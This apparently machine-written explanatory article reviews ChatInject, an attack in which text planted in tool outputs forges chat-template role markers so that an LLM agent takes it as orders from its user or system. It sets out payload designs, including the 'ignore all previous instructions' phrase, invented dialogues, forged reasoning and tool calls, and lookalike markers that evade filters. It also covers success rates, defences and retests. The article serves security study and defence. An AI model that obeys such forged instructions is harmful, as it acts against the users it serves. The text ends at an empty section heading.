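# ChatInject: prompt injection with forged chat templates against LLM agents

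## Chat templates and prompt injection before ChatInject

ChatInject is an attack on AI agents, programs in which a large language model calls software tools to read messages, search the web, send email or move money. The attacker plants text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or product review, and adds copies of the markers that identify who is speaking, so that the model mistakes the text for an order from its user or developer. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) reported that forged markers raised the average success rate of such attacks from 5.18% to 32.05% on one benchmark and from 15.13% to 45.90% on another.

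### How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with a numeric id in the model's vocabulary. The model predicts the next token in a sequence, appends it and repeats. Chat models work the same way, as Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates*, a guide for users of its model-running software. An application stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. Software then uses a chat template, a fixed format, to turn the messages into a single stream for the model. The role marker is the part of the template that identifies the speaker (system, user, assistant or tool).

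In an example from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks an assistant whether a certain dentist has good reviews on a health app. Suppose the developer's system message gives the model two tools, one for reading reviews and one for booking appointments. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the reviews to the conversation. The model then receives the conversation as one continuous text, which contains [SYSTEM] and the developer's instructions, [USER] and the question, [ASSISTANT] and the tool call, [TOOL] and the reviews, and finally a second [ASSISTANT] with nothing after it. That last marker cues the model to answer. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

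Markers differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they come from the same base model, and either would perform far worse with the wrong set.

In the dentist example, the reviews are in the same stream as the developer's instructions. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, call this a structural weakness. They write that a template gives the conversation a logical order, but nothing in how the model processes tokens separates instructions from untrusted data. A reviewer can try to exploit this by writing [USER] in the middle of a review to start a new message.

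Ordinary punctuation doesn't protect against prompt injection, because whoever writes the untrusted text can type the same punctuation. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison argued against a training video's advice to put untrusted text between rows of backticks.

Model developers can mark boundaries better with reserved tokens, also called special tokens. These are vocabulary entries set aside for template markers, each with its own id and learned vector (the list of numbers by which the model represents it). In many templates, only the markers for the start and end of a message are reserved tokens, and the role name after the start marker is an ordinary word. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model can then use a simple and reliable rule to identify who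 wrote a passage, which is to go back to the most recent reserved token and read the role name after it.

The rule holds only if the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, never produces a reserved token from the content of a message. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed an explanation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and tested it on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. In that model, the marker that opens an assistant message is a single token with the id 32001. A tokenizer that treats the same characters as plain text splits them into six smaller tokens, so a forged marker has different ids from a real one. Many implementations failed to make this distinction, though Hugging Face's library had offered a setting for it since August 2023. OpenAI's tokenizer library is stricter by default and raises an error if its input contains the text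 of a reserved token, because such tokens can "trick a model" into unwanted behaviour, according to a comment in a copy of the source code hosted by GeneNetwork.

In 2023, OpenAI published a note on Chat Markup Language (ChatML), the template its ChatGPT models then used. The note, which edwardzjl (2023) copied as *openai's chat markup language*, shows the same conversation in two forms. The first is a structured list that keeps the template's markers separate from the text. The second is a single raw string, which OpenAI labelled unsafe because a user can type marker syntax into it, "similar to SQL injections".

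Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in a visitor's input, the visitor can type punctuation that closes the data field and then add commands. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never parses data as a command. Reserved tokens protect role markers in much the same way. OpenAI hoped for more than that. Because ChatML shows the model where each piece of text comes from, the company saw a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections".

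The comparison with SQL injection is imperfect because a database's parser follows rules that programmers wrote, whereas a model has learned from examples what a marker means and may have learned to respond to text that merely looks like one. In 2026, researchers took up the question of whether a marker's authority comes from the reserved token or the visible text. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against the analogy altogether. Prompt injection may be much worse than SQL injection and harder to counter, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The NCSC's post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes a system built on a language model as "inherently confusable" and recommends using conventional software to limit what it can do, rather than relying on keeping malicious text out.

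### Indirect prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Prompt injection overrides a model's instructions with adversarial text. Early researchers assumed that the user typed this text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which someone else supplies it, and named them indirect prompt injection. An attacker can leave instructions on a public page for a search to retrieve, or email them to an inbox that an assistant reads. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, followed instructions that Greshake and colleagues had placed in text invisible to human visitors. The attacker needs little technical skill and no access to the model. In the dentist example, the reviewer never talks to the model, but the review is an instruction to book an appointment, and the attack succeeds if the agent books it.

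In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) attributed the weakness to models not ranking instructions by their source. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to everything. They proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, and user messages should outrank tool output. A model should still obey a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a customer asks. The model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with higher-ranked ones, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

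Wallace and colleagues used examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking. For tool output, they made the simplifying assumption that every instruction in a search result is illegitimate. They trained one model by reinforcement learning to plant misleading instructions in search results, then trained the target model to give the answer it would have given without them. The trained model was 63% better at protecting its system message. Its robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, it sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests.

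OpenAI still trains its models this way, now with a separate rank for developers between system and user. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that further training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one test of conflicts between developer and user instructions.

A model that has learned to rank instructions must first determine the rank of each passage, which it does using the template's markers. An attacker can forge these markers to pose as the user. This gains nothing against a model that obeys any instruction it finds, but it is the obvious way to attack a model that has learned to disregard tool output. Edelman and colleagues call the tactic role spoofing and distinguish it from attacks that try to make a model forget the hierarchy, because role spoofing works only if the model follows the hierarchy.

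Ordinary training data probably add to the effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to trust privileged roles even from data that nobody designed to teach this. Chat logs and agent transcripts now form a large part of training data, and the assistants in them nearly always do what the system message asks. On this view, correct labelling becomes a security requirement, because a model will also trust text that is falsely labelled as privileged.

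### Template markers in earlier jailbreaks

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, examined how users can exploit chat templates to get around a model's safety training. These attacks are possible because the template binds the model but not the user. In a format mismatch attack, the user omits or alters the markers the model expects, which makes safety training tied to the usual format less effective. In a message overflow attack, the user's text extends past the end of the user message into the space for the model's reply and supplies the first words of a compliant answer, which the model then tends to complete.

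Jiang and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests on eight models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and got harmful answers from all of them. The strongest overflow variant had a 100% success rate on Llama 3, though by a lenient measure that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of the attack, removed most of the vulnerability but made the model markedly worse at ordinary tasks.

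*Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used the marker that separates a user's input from the model's output. When a user forges this marker, the model treats the text after it as its own output and continues it. Zhou and colleagues added the forged marker to four existing jailbreak methods and reported an average gain of about 40%. One method's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 0 to 74%, but another's on GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 67%.

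Both papers concern a user who attacks the model to get something that safety training has taught it to refuse to everyone, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who controls only a piece of retrieved text. The attacker may want something that is ordinarily the agent's job, such as booking an appointment or paying a bill, and the only thing wrong with the request is who made it. So while overflow attacks and Virtual Context forge the assistant's words, an injector wants to be mistaken for the user or the system. The injector's task is also harder in one respect, because Chang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the user's request or the agent's hidden instructions and who gets a single attempt with no chance to reply.

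### How InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure an attack

Chang and colleagues tested ChatInject on two public benchmarks that give the agent quite different tasks. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door, and the other 32 steal data.

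Each benchmark case starts from the assumption that the agent has already called the right tool for the user. The agent then receives one poisoned response, and the test checks what it does next. In a direct-harm case, the attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool. In a data-stealing case, the agent must first fetch the private data and then send them to the attacker. GPT-4 makes up the fetched data so that the test can continue to the second step. Zhan and colleagues mainly report the attack's success rate among valid outputs, which exclude replies too garbled to classify.

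They also reran every case with the attacker's instruction preceded by a sentence telling the model to ignore everything earlier. The success rate against an agent built on GPT-4 with a general-purpose prompt rose from 24% to 47%. Against a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool use, it rose only from 6.6% to 7.1%. Chang and colleagues compare their attack with a similar plain-text injection, which combines an attention-grabbing sentence with an instruction and has no role markers.

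In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected that a test of this kind never checks whether the agent can plan or finish the user's job. Their benchmark simulates whole applications, with inboxes, calendars and bank accounts that change as the agent acts. A task can take up to 18 tool calls, and the injected text appears where an outsider's words naturally would. The first release pairs 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals across four settings, for 629 cases. Chang and colleagues used three of the settings (Slack, travel and banking), which contain 389 of those cases. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

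After each run, fixed code inspects the simulated application to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this check over a language model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

These tests use two measures. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. Utility under attack, which only AgentDojo provides, is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent still completes while an injection is present. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack cause no side effects. The two measures need not add up to 100%, since an agent can fail the user without doing what the attacker wanted. Utility under attack is hard to interpret without the agent's score when there is no attack, which in 2024 was below 66% for every model tested.

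A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggested that a weaker model may follow the injected instructions but fail to complete the attacker's task, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack.

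## September 2025: how ChatInject works and how often it succeeded

Chang and colleagues at Chung-Ang University in Seoul released the ChatInject paper on 26 September 2025, revised it on 30 January 2026 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. ChatInject can leave the wording of an injection unchanged and forge the chat-template markers around it, whereas earlier attackers had concentrated on the wording.

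### What the attacker controls

Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only part of what one tool returns and does not see the user's request or the agent's prompts. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out every step of the attacker's instruction, often by calling a second tool unrelated to the user's request.

In the main experiments, the attacker also knows which model runs the agent, because the forged markers copy that model's own ("native") template. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish their templates, so copying one is easy. Finding out which model a company's agent uses may be harder. The researchers separately tested attacks with "foreign" templates, which come from other models.

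In the paper's banking example, a user asks how much they spent in March 2022, and the agent fetches the account's transactions. One transaction's subject line contains an instruction to change the user's password. When the instruction is in plain text, the agent remarks that the transaction history seems to contain an inappropriate request, then gives the user the total. In the ChatInject version, the subject line closes the tool's message, then has [SYSTEM] before an attention-grabbing sentence, [USER] before the instruction and a final [ASSISTANT] with nothing after it. The agent changes the password, tells the user the update succeeded and never answers the question about spending.

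### Four payloads

The researchers combined two kinds of content with two kinds of formatting, which gave them four payloads to compare.

| | Plain text | Forged markers |
|---|---|---|
| **Single instruction** | Plain-text injection: an attention-grabbing sentence, then the attacker's instruction | Single-instruction ChatInject: the same words under forged system and user markers |
| **Invented dialogue** | Plain-text dialogue: a conversation with each speaker named in ordinary words, as in a play script | Multi-turn ChatInject: the same conversation with each message under a forged role marker |

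The attention-grabbing sentence tells the model to ignore all previous instructions. Single-instruction ChatInject puts this sentence in a forged system message and the attacker's instruction in a forged user message, without changing their wording. Any difference in success therefore comes from the markers. It is unclear which marker matters most, because the payload forges the end of the tool's message, both roles and the cue for a reply all at once.

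The invented dialogue borrows a technique from jailbreaks. People who talk directly to a model often get further by working up to a request over several turns than by making it outright. An injector gets only one attempt, but can use it to insert a whole conversation with both sides already written. If the model takes the forged markers for real ones, it can't distinguish that conversation from one that happened.

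Suppose the attacker wants the agent to send a payment that includes the model of the user's phone, which would be an odd request without context. In the dialogue that Chang and colleagues sketch, a forged [USER] message asks what the transaction requires. A forged [ASSISTANT] message replies that a compatibility check needs the phone model, so the assistant appears to have raised the matter itself. A second forged [USER] message then asks the agent to send the payment with the phone model included.

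The researchers wrote a system message by hand that presents the attacker's instruction as an additional request from the user. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn conversation for each instruction. They asked it to invent a situation in which the instruction seems necessary, break the instruction into harmless-looking steps and have the assistant agree to carry it out. Because the attacker doesn't know what the user asked for, the forged assistant promises to finish the "original task" without naming it. The researchers read every conversation, restored any part of the instruction that was missing or changed, and revised contrived scenarios.

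### Success rates

The main experiment covered six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, Z.AI's GLM-4.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 and xAI's Grok-2. Each model was tested on all of InjecAgent and the three AgentDojo settings.

The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model always picks its most probable next token. They accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies hosting them. Those companies' software turned the forged markers into tokens, so the results don't show whether the models received reserved tokens or ordinary text that resembled them.

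The table gives attack success rates in percent, with simple averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain-text injection | Single-instruction ChatInject | Plain-text dialogue | Multi-turn ChatInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 65.9 |
| | GPT-oss | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| | Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 88.3 |
| | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.1 | 71.5 |
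| | Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 17.2 | 61.0 |
| | Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| | *Average* | 15.13 | 45.90 | 7.72 | 52.33 |
| AgentDojo | Qwen-3 | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| | GPT-oss | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| | Llama-4 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| | GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| | Kimi-K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| | Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| | *Average* | 5.18 | 32.05 | 19.97 | 38.97 |

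When the injected content was the same, forged markers raised the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons. Three of the rises are too small to mean much: Grok-2's with a single instruction on InjecAgent, and Grok-2's and Kimi-K2's with the dialogue on AgentDojo. Each is under two percentage points, while Chang and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals extend roughly two to five points either side of these rates. Most of the other rises are far larger than those margins. GLM-4.5 never followed the plain-text injection in 1,054 InjecAgent cases, but it followed the same words in forged markers 57.3% of the time. Attacks on GPT-oss succeeded in one of 389 AgentDojo cases without forged markers and in about 200 with them.

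Llama-4 alone accounts for over half of the plain-text average on InjecAgent. Without it, that average falls from 15.13% to 8.1% and the ChatInject average from 45.90% to 39.2%, which makes the relative increase larger. Llama-4 was the easiest model to attack on InjecAgent but among the hardest on AgentDojo. It may have been unable to finish the attacker's tasks on AgentDojo, since it completed only 22.8% of the user tasks there when not under attack.

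Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their templates. Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5 have concise, explicit role markers and became much easier to attack, whereas Grok-2 separates messages with one light marker and names the roles in ordinary words, so a forgery may carry less authority. This explanation fits the InjecAgent results for those three models but fits the AgentDojo results less well, because the success rate against Grok-2 tripled there, from 6.1% to 19.3%. The rate against GPT-oss, whose template also has explicit markers, rose by 14 points on one benchmark and 51 on the other. The six models also differ in size, training and ability, so comparing them can suggest this explanation but can't establish it.

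For checking these figures against the paper, the raw rates are more reliable than the differences. The caption of the main table labels every difference as relative to the plain-text injection, but the differences for multi-turn ChatInject are relative to the plain-text dialogue. The conference paper also lists a rise of 18.8 points for Grok-2 on InjecAgent, but the correct figure is 8.8 (10.4 minus 1.6). Chang and colleagues give the correct figure on their project page.

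### How much the dialogue helped

The invented dialogue raised success rates less consistently than the forged markers did. Multi-turn ChatInject had the highest average success rate on both benchmarks, but its advantage over the single-instruction version came entirely from Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5. Across the other four models, the average was almost the same on InjecAgent (44.2% with the dialogue, 44.7% without) and slightly lower on AgentDojo (26.3% with, 29.3% without). The dialogue lowered the success rate for Kimi-K2 on both benchmarks, Grok-2 on InjecAgent and Llama-4 on AgentDojo.

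The plain-text dialogue's effect depended on the benchmark. On InjecAgent, it halved the average success rate, from 15.13% to 7.72%, mainly because Llama-4 and Grok-2 obeyed it much less often than the order to ignore previous instructions. On AgentDojo, it nearly quadrupled the average, from 5.18% to 19.97%, with Qwen-3 accounting for half of the new total. Chang and colleagues report a plain-text dialogue average of 13.8% and call this a modest improvement, but that figure pools the two benchmarks, which hides the drop on InjecAgent.

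The paper also describes a strong synergy between the dialogue and the markers. The InjecAgent results support this, as forging the markers added 31 points to the success rate of a single instruction and 45 to that of a dialogue. On AgentDojo, the markers added less to the dialogue (19 points) than to the single instruction (27). The plain-text dialogue beat single-instruction ChatInject against Qwen-3 and Grok-2 on AgentDojo, although the paper reports that forged markers outperform both plain-text attacks on every model.

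Chang and colleagues also varied the number of turns in the dialogues and found that the success rate stayed roughly level, which suggests that the attack does not depend on gradual persuasion. The style of persuasion mattered more. Dialogues that used time pressure or the threat of social punishment generally succeeded most often, and those that used negotiation succeeded least often.

GPT-4.1 generated all the dialogues, which the researchers acknowledge may not capture the variety of real persuasion. Nobody had collected human-written dialogues for prompt injection, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to redirect human-written multi-turn jailbreaks towards tool calls. On AgentDojo, these adapted dialogues succeeded 76.3% of the time against Qwen-3, compared with 80.5% for the original GPT-4.1 dialogues, and 27.5% against GLM-4.5, compared with 48.1%. Chang and colleagues take this as support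 for their method, but it is weak evidence about human attackers because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the human dialogues too. The paper's other stated limitations include the lack of a detailed study of the models' internals, although another appendix reports a short one.

### Imitating the model's reasoning and tool calls

Many agents' templates also have markers for the model's private reasoning and for its tool calls. The researchers tested two additions to single-instruction ChatInject that exploit these markers. One adds forged reasoning in which the model seems to have already agreed to the attacker's instruction. The other adds forged text, formatted as a tool call, that restates the instruction and the need to use tools. This text names the agent's tools on InjecAgent, where the attacker knows them, but refers to tools only in general terms on AgentDojo, where the attacker doesn't.

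Five of the six models have tool-call markers, and forging them raised the average success rate against those five from 51.5% to 58.8% on InjecAgent and from 34.6% to 43.4% on AgentDojo. Multi-turn ChatInject averaged 60.7% and 41.8% against the same models, so a forged tool call of a line or two did about as well as an invented conversation. On AgentDojo, the success rate rose most against GLM-4.5, from 20.3% to 36.0%. It fell against GPT-oss from 51.4% to 47.4%, though a drop of that size could be chance.

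Forged reasoning, which the researchers could test on three models, helped less. It raised the success rate by 12 percentage points against GLM-4.5 on InjecAgent and by 11 against Qwen-3 on AgentDojo. In the other tests, it raised or lowered the rate by less than five points. The researchers did not combine either addition with the invented dialogue, partly because doing so might have revealed the attacker's instruction.

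### What happened to the user's task

ChatInject also reduced the share of users' tasks that the models completed on AgentDojo. The six models completed an average of 63.5% without any attack, 46.4% with the plain-text injection, and 32.6% with single-instruction ChatInject. Qwen-3 had the largest drop under ChatInject, from 80.7% with no attack to 28.3%. It completed 50.9% with the plain-text injection.

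An injection can do damage even when the agent doesn't obey it, so the attack success rate alone understates the harm. The plain-text injection hijacked GPT-oss in one of 389 cases, but the model's utility fell from 66.7% to 19.6%. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-oss repeatedly detoured through other tool calls and then stopped early.

The attacker's wording accounts for some of the loss. The single-instruction payloads instruct the model to ignore everything that came before, including the user's request, whereas the dialogue asks for the attacker's task in addition to the user's. Consistent with this, Kimi-K2 completed 35.0% of user tasks under single-instruction ChatInject, 69.9% under the multi-turn version, and 77.2% with no attack. However, it also followed the attacker's instructions less often in the multi-turn version, and other models did not recover in the same way. Under multi-turn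 ChatInject, Qwen-3 completed only 27.5% of user tasks and GPT-oss 8.0%. Agents completed even fewer user tasks when the dialogue was longer, although longer dialogues did not hijack them more often. They completed more when the dialogue appealed to authority or negotiated than when it used other styles.

Some operators would want an agent to stop work when it notices an injection, but AgentDojo counts that as a failure to complete the user's task, so lower utility isn't always a bad sign. Chang and colleagues respond that such a stop also counts as a failed attack, so utility and attack success have to be read together.

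## Transfer to other models, tests of defences, and retests by others

All of those success rates come from attacks that forged the target model's own template. Chang and colleagues also tested whether markers copied from one model work on another and reported "strong transferability". Their figures support this for some models, but between most pairs of open models, the copied markers helped little or made the attack less successful.

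### Measuring how alike two templates are

The researchers expected a forgery to work better the more it resembled the target's own template, so they needed a number for resemblance. They joined each template's system, user and assistant markers into one string and fed it to a language model. The model's last layer produces a vector for every token in the string. The researchers averaged these vectors and scaled the result to length 1:

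E = h̄ / ‖h̄‖, where h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

Here h₁ to h_L are the last-layer vectors of the string's L tokens. The similarity of templates A and B is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, E(A) · E(B), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Both templates go through the same model, so the similarity reflects how that model represents them. To save computing power, the researchers used smaller models from the Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4 families instead of the full-size targets.

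On AgentDojo, attacks tended to succeed more often when the forged template was more similar to the target model's own. Against Qwen-3, the success rates, from the most similar foreign template to the least, were 47.0% for Kimi-K2, 36.0% for GPT-oss, 27.3% for Llama-4, 15.4% for GLM-4.5 and 19.2% for Grok-2. The trend was weaker against GPT-oss.

The same ranking explains much less on InjecAgent. There, Kimi-K2's template succeeded against Qwen-3 35.8% of the time, while the other four templates scored between 3.0% and 4.1%, below the 8.6% for plain text. Kimi-K2's template closes each message with the same marker as Qwen-3's, so the attack may have worked because of that one real marker rather than any broad similarity between the templates.

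Chang and colleagues also replaced the characters in each model's own markers with lookalikes from other alphabets. The altered markers look the same to a person, but to the models they were less similar to the originals than any foreign template was. The attack did about as well as plain text, with success rates of 17.5% against Qwen-3, 0.3% against GPT-oss and 1.5% against Llama-4.

### Foreign templates on open and closed models

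The paper singles out Qwen-3's template for transferring well, with average success rates of 21.4% on InjecAgent and 16.8% on AgentDojo, including attacks on Qwen-3 itself. On the other five open models, the template succeeded about 17.8% of the time on InjecAgent, compared with 16.5% for plain text, and 9.2% on AgentDojo, compared with 2.7%. The small gain on InjecAgent came from Kimi-K2, where Qwen-3's markers raised the success rate from 15.6% to 53.7%. The markers lowered the rate on Llama-4 from 50.1% to 22.2% and did not noticeably help on the other three models.

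Other foreign templates, including one from Google's Gemma-3, mostly did worse. Across every pairing of an open model with a foreign template, the average success rate on InjecAgent was 11.4%, compared with 15.1% for plain text against the same targets. On AgentDojo, it was 8.9%, compared with 5.3% for plain text and about 32% for native templates.

The researchers then attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, three closed models whose developers don't publish their templates. They tried seven open templates on each. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

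| Benchmark | Target | Plain text | Template from the same company | Best template | Templates that beat plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 9.6 | 23.6 | 31.7 (Qwen-3) | 3 of 7 |
| | Grok-3 | 2.3 | 19.7 | 50.9 (Gemma-3) | 7 of 7 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.4 | 20.2 | 27.4 (Qwen-3) | 7 of 7 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 6.4 | 40.1 | 40.1 (GPT-oss) | 5 of 7 |
| | Grok-3 | 8.2 | 37.0 | 37.0 (Grok-2) | 7 of 7 |
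| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.2 | 10.3 | 10.3 (Gemma-3) | 2 of 7 |

Transfer to closed models was stronger than transfer between open ones, except for Gemini-2.5-Pro on AgentDojo. In that case, five of the seven templates did worse than plain text, and the best template's lead was within the margin of error.

Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use templates similar to those of the same company's open models. The AgentDojo results fit this, since each of the three closed models was most vulnerable to its own company's template. On InjecAgent, however, another company's template worked best against each model, and the highest success rate came from using Google's template on xAI's model. A high success rate therefore doesn't reliably show what a hidden template looks like.

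An attacker who can't identify the model can also put several templates into one payload. On AgentDojo, mixed payloads worked better than plain text against Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4, and their results varied much less than those of a single template picked at random. The mixture always included the target's own template, so the experiment shows that adding other templates doesn't stop the attack from working, but it didn't test how well a mixture works against a closed model whose template isn't included.

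### The paper's tests of defences

The researchers tested five existing defences on Qwen-3 and Grok-3. Two are detectors that scan each tool output before the agent reads it. ProtectAI's detector is a small classifier fine-tuned to recognise injections. Lakera Guard is a commercial service whose training data include attacks devised by players of Gandalf, Lakera's prompt-injection game.

The other three defences change what the agent reads. The first adds a warning to the system message to obey only the user and ignore instructions in tool outputs, including any formatted with role names. The second puts symbols around every tool output and tells the model never to obey anything between them. The third repeats the user's request after each tool output, so the model reads it after any injection.

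All three prompt-based defences failed by the paper's standard, because with any of them in place, ChatInject still succeeded more often than plain text did against the same model with no defence. This standard is hard to meet, since single-instruction ChatInject succeeded about three times as often as plain text against undefended Qwen-3. A defence could halve ChatInject's success rate and still fail. Chang and colleagues state on their project page that these defences often increase the success rate, but a comparison with a different attack can't establish that. It is still surprising that the warning didn't do better, because it described the attack almost exactly.

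The detectors lowered the success rate of every payload, but the agents also completed far fewer user tasks. When a detector flags a tool output, the agent loses all of it, including the transactions or reviews that the user asked about. ProtectAI's detector also flagged a lot of harmless text. The plain-text dialogue got past the detectors more often than the same dialogue in forged markers, which suggests that the detectors respond more to the markers than to the persuasion.

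Filters that strip exact role markers also proved insufficient. The researchers produced versions of the attack that such filters would miss, and these still worked better than plain-text injections on three models.

### SecAlign and CaMeL

Chang and colleagues did not test models trained to resist injection, or systems that limit what an agent can do once an injection has succeeded. *SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to resist injection by pairing each input that contains an injection with two replies, one to the real instruction and one to the injected instruction, and training the model to prefer the first. This reduced the success rate of the strongest injection tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct to 8%.

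Researchers have since tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger Llama model trained in a similar way. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that the training cut the success rate of ordinary injections on AgentDojo from 18.7% to 0.0%, but injections that lay dormant until a later user message still succeeded 11.8% of the time. *Heads of Security* (2026) found a success rate of 5% on 100 InjecAgent cases, against 16% for the undefended model. SecAlign's own test set-up gives a rate of only 0.5% on that benchmark, but when *Heads of Security* reproduced it, 90–95% of the model's outputs were invalid. Some of the injections therefore probably failed because the model could not call tools, not because it resisted them.

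Training can also make a model worse at using harmless content. *SecFid* measures this as fidelity, which was 71.0–73.9% for two SecAlign models and 96.5% for an undefended Llama 3.3 70B.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe CaMeL as one of a family of defences that enforce a fixed policy outside the model. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the agent's tool calls against the policy. A forged marker might still fool the model, but the resulting tool call would also have to satisfy the policy. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL on other kinds of injection and found that attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% without a defence. However, agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3% of user tasks even when there was no attack.

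Nobody appears to have published a test of SecAlign or CaMeL against ChatInject. SecAlign's results on plain text may not carry over, because a model trained to ignore instructions inside untrusted data must identify where the data end, and ChatInject forges that boundary. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested forged markers against a defence that changes how software tokenizes untrusted text.

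### Phantom and the choice of baseline

Retests by other groups show that ChatInject's advantage over plain text depends heavily on the wording of the plain text. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues compared ChatInject with their own attack, Phantom, which also forges template markers but finds effective ones by automated search. They ran both attacks with the same message content in all four AgentDojo settings against eight models, seven of them closed. On average, Phantom succeeded 79.76% of the time, ChatInject 38.46% and plain text 39.86%.

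The plain-text attack in this comparison was much stronger than the one in the ChatInject paper. Deng and colleagues tried five wordings and kept the best, a message supplied with AgentDojo that is written as a signed note from the user and asks the agent to do one other thing first. The order to ignore all previous instructions, which Chang and colleagues used, averaged only 4.38% on the same eight models. A well-written plain-text message, presented as coming from the user but without any markers, did about as well as ChatInject here.

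Success also depends on how the template is forged. Deng and colleagues tested a simpler attack, which put a forged assistant reply and user request into the published template of a related open model. Its success rate averaged 54.09%, well above that of plain text. Against GPT-4.1 in Workspace, AgentDojo's office setting, it succeeded 29.87% of the time, while ChatInject never succeeded. The two attacks are very similar, so the gap probably reflects details of how the researchers built them.

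Another difference is that Deng and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. When they turned it on for one model, Qwen-Flash, ChatInject's average rose from 30.8% to 66.0% and plain text's from 29.7% to 49.3%, so ChatInject regained a clear lead. Phantom also had the advantage of querying the target repeatedly and keeping what worked, whereas ChatInject used a fixed template.

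A model that resists plain-text injections can still follow injections with forged markers. Gemini-3-Flash followed the signed note in only 3.50% of cases but followed Phantom's payloads in 90.69%. This matters for newer models such as Qwen3.8-27B, which already has low attack success rates on AgentDojo with no added defence, according to *RAISED* (2026).

Deng and colleagues tested three defences in the Workspace setting. On Qwen-Flash, ChatInject's success rate fell from 27.92% to 21.43% with delimiters, 15.58% with a filter that removes marker-like tags, and zero with a detector. Phantom still succeeded 54.55% of the time with delimiters, 50.00% with the filter and 12.34% with the detector. As in the original paper, the detector also reduced the number of user tasks completed. Under ChatInject, Qwen-Flash completed 29.87% of them without the detector and 9.09% with it.

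The researchers also tried Phantom on 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company's infrastructure. They report over 70 vulnerabilities, all confirmed by the vendors, including some that let an attacker run commands or steal private data. In one case, they planted a payload in the comments on a public web page. When an agent on Alibaba Cloud visited the page to summarise it, they gained full control of its cloud desktop. The total doesn't measure ChatInject's success rate, because the templates were Phantom's and the agents were not a random sample of those in use. But the attacks show that forged markers can reach and hijack models in commercial products.

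### The August 2026 retest

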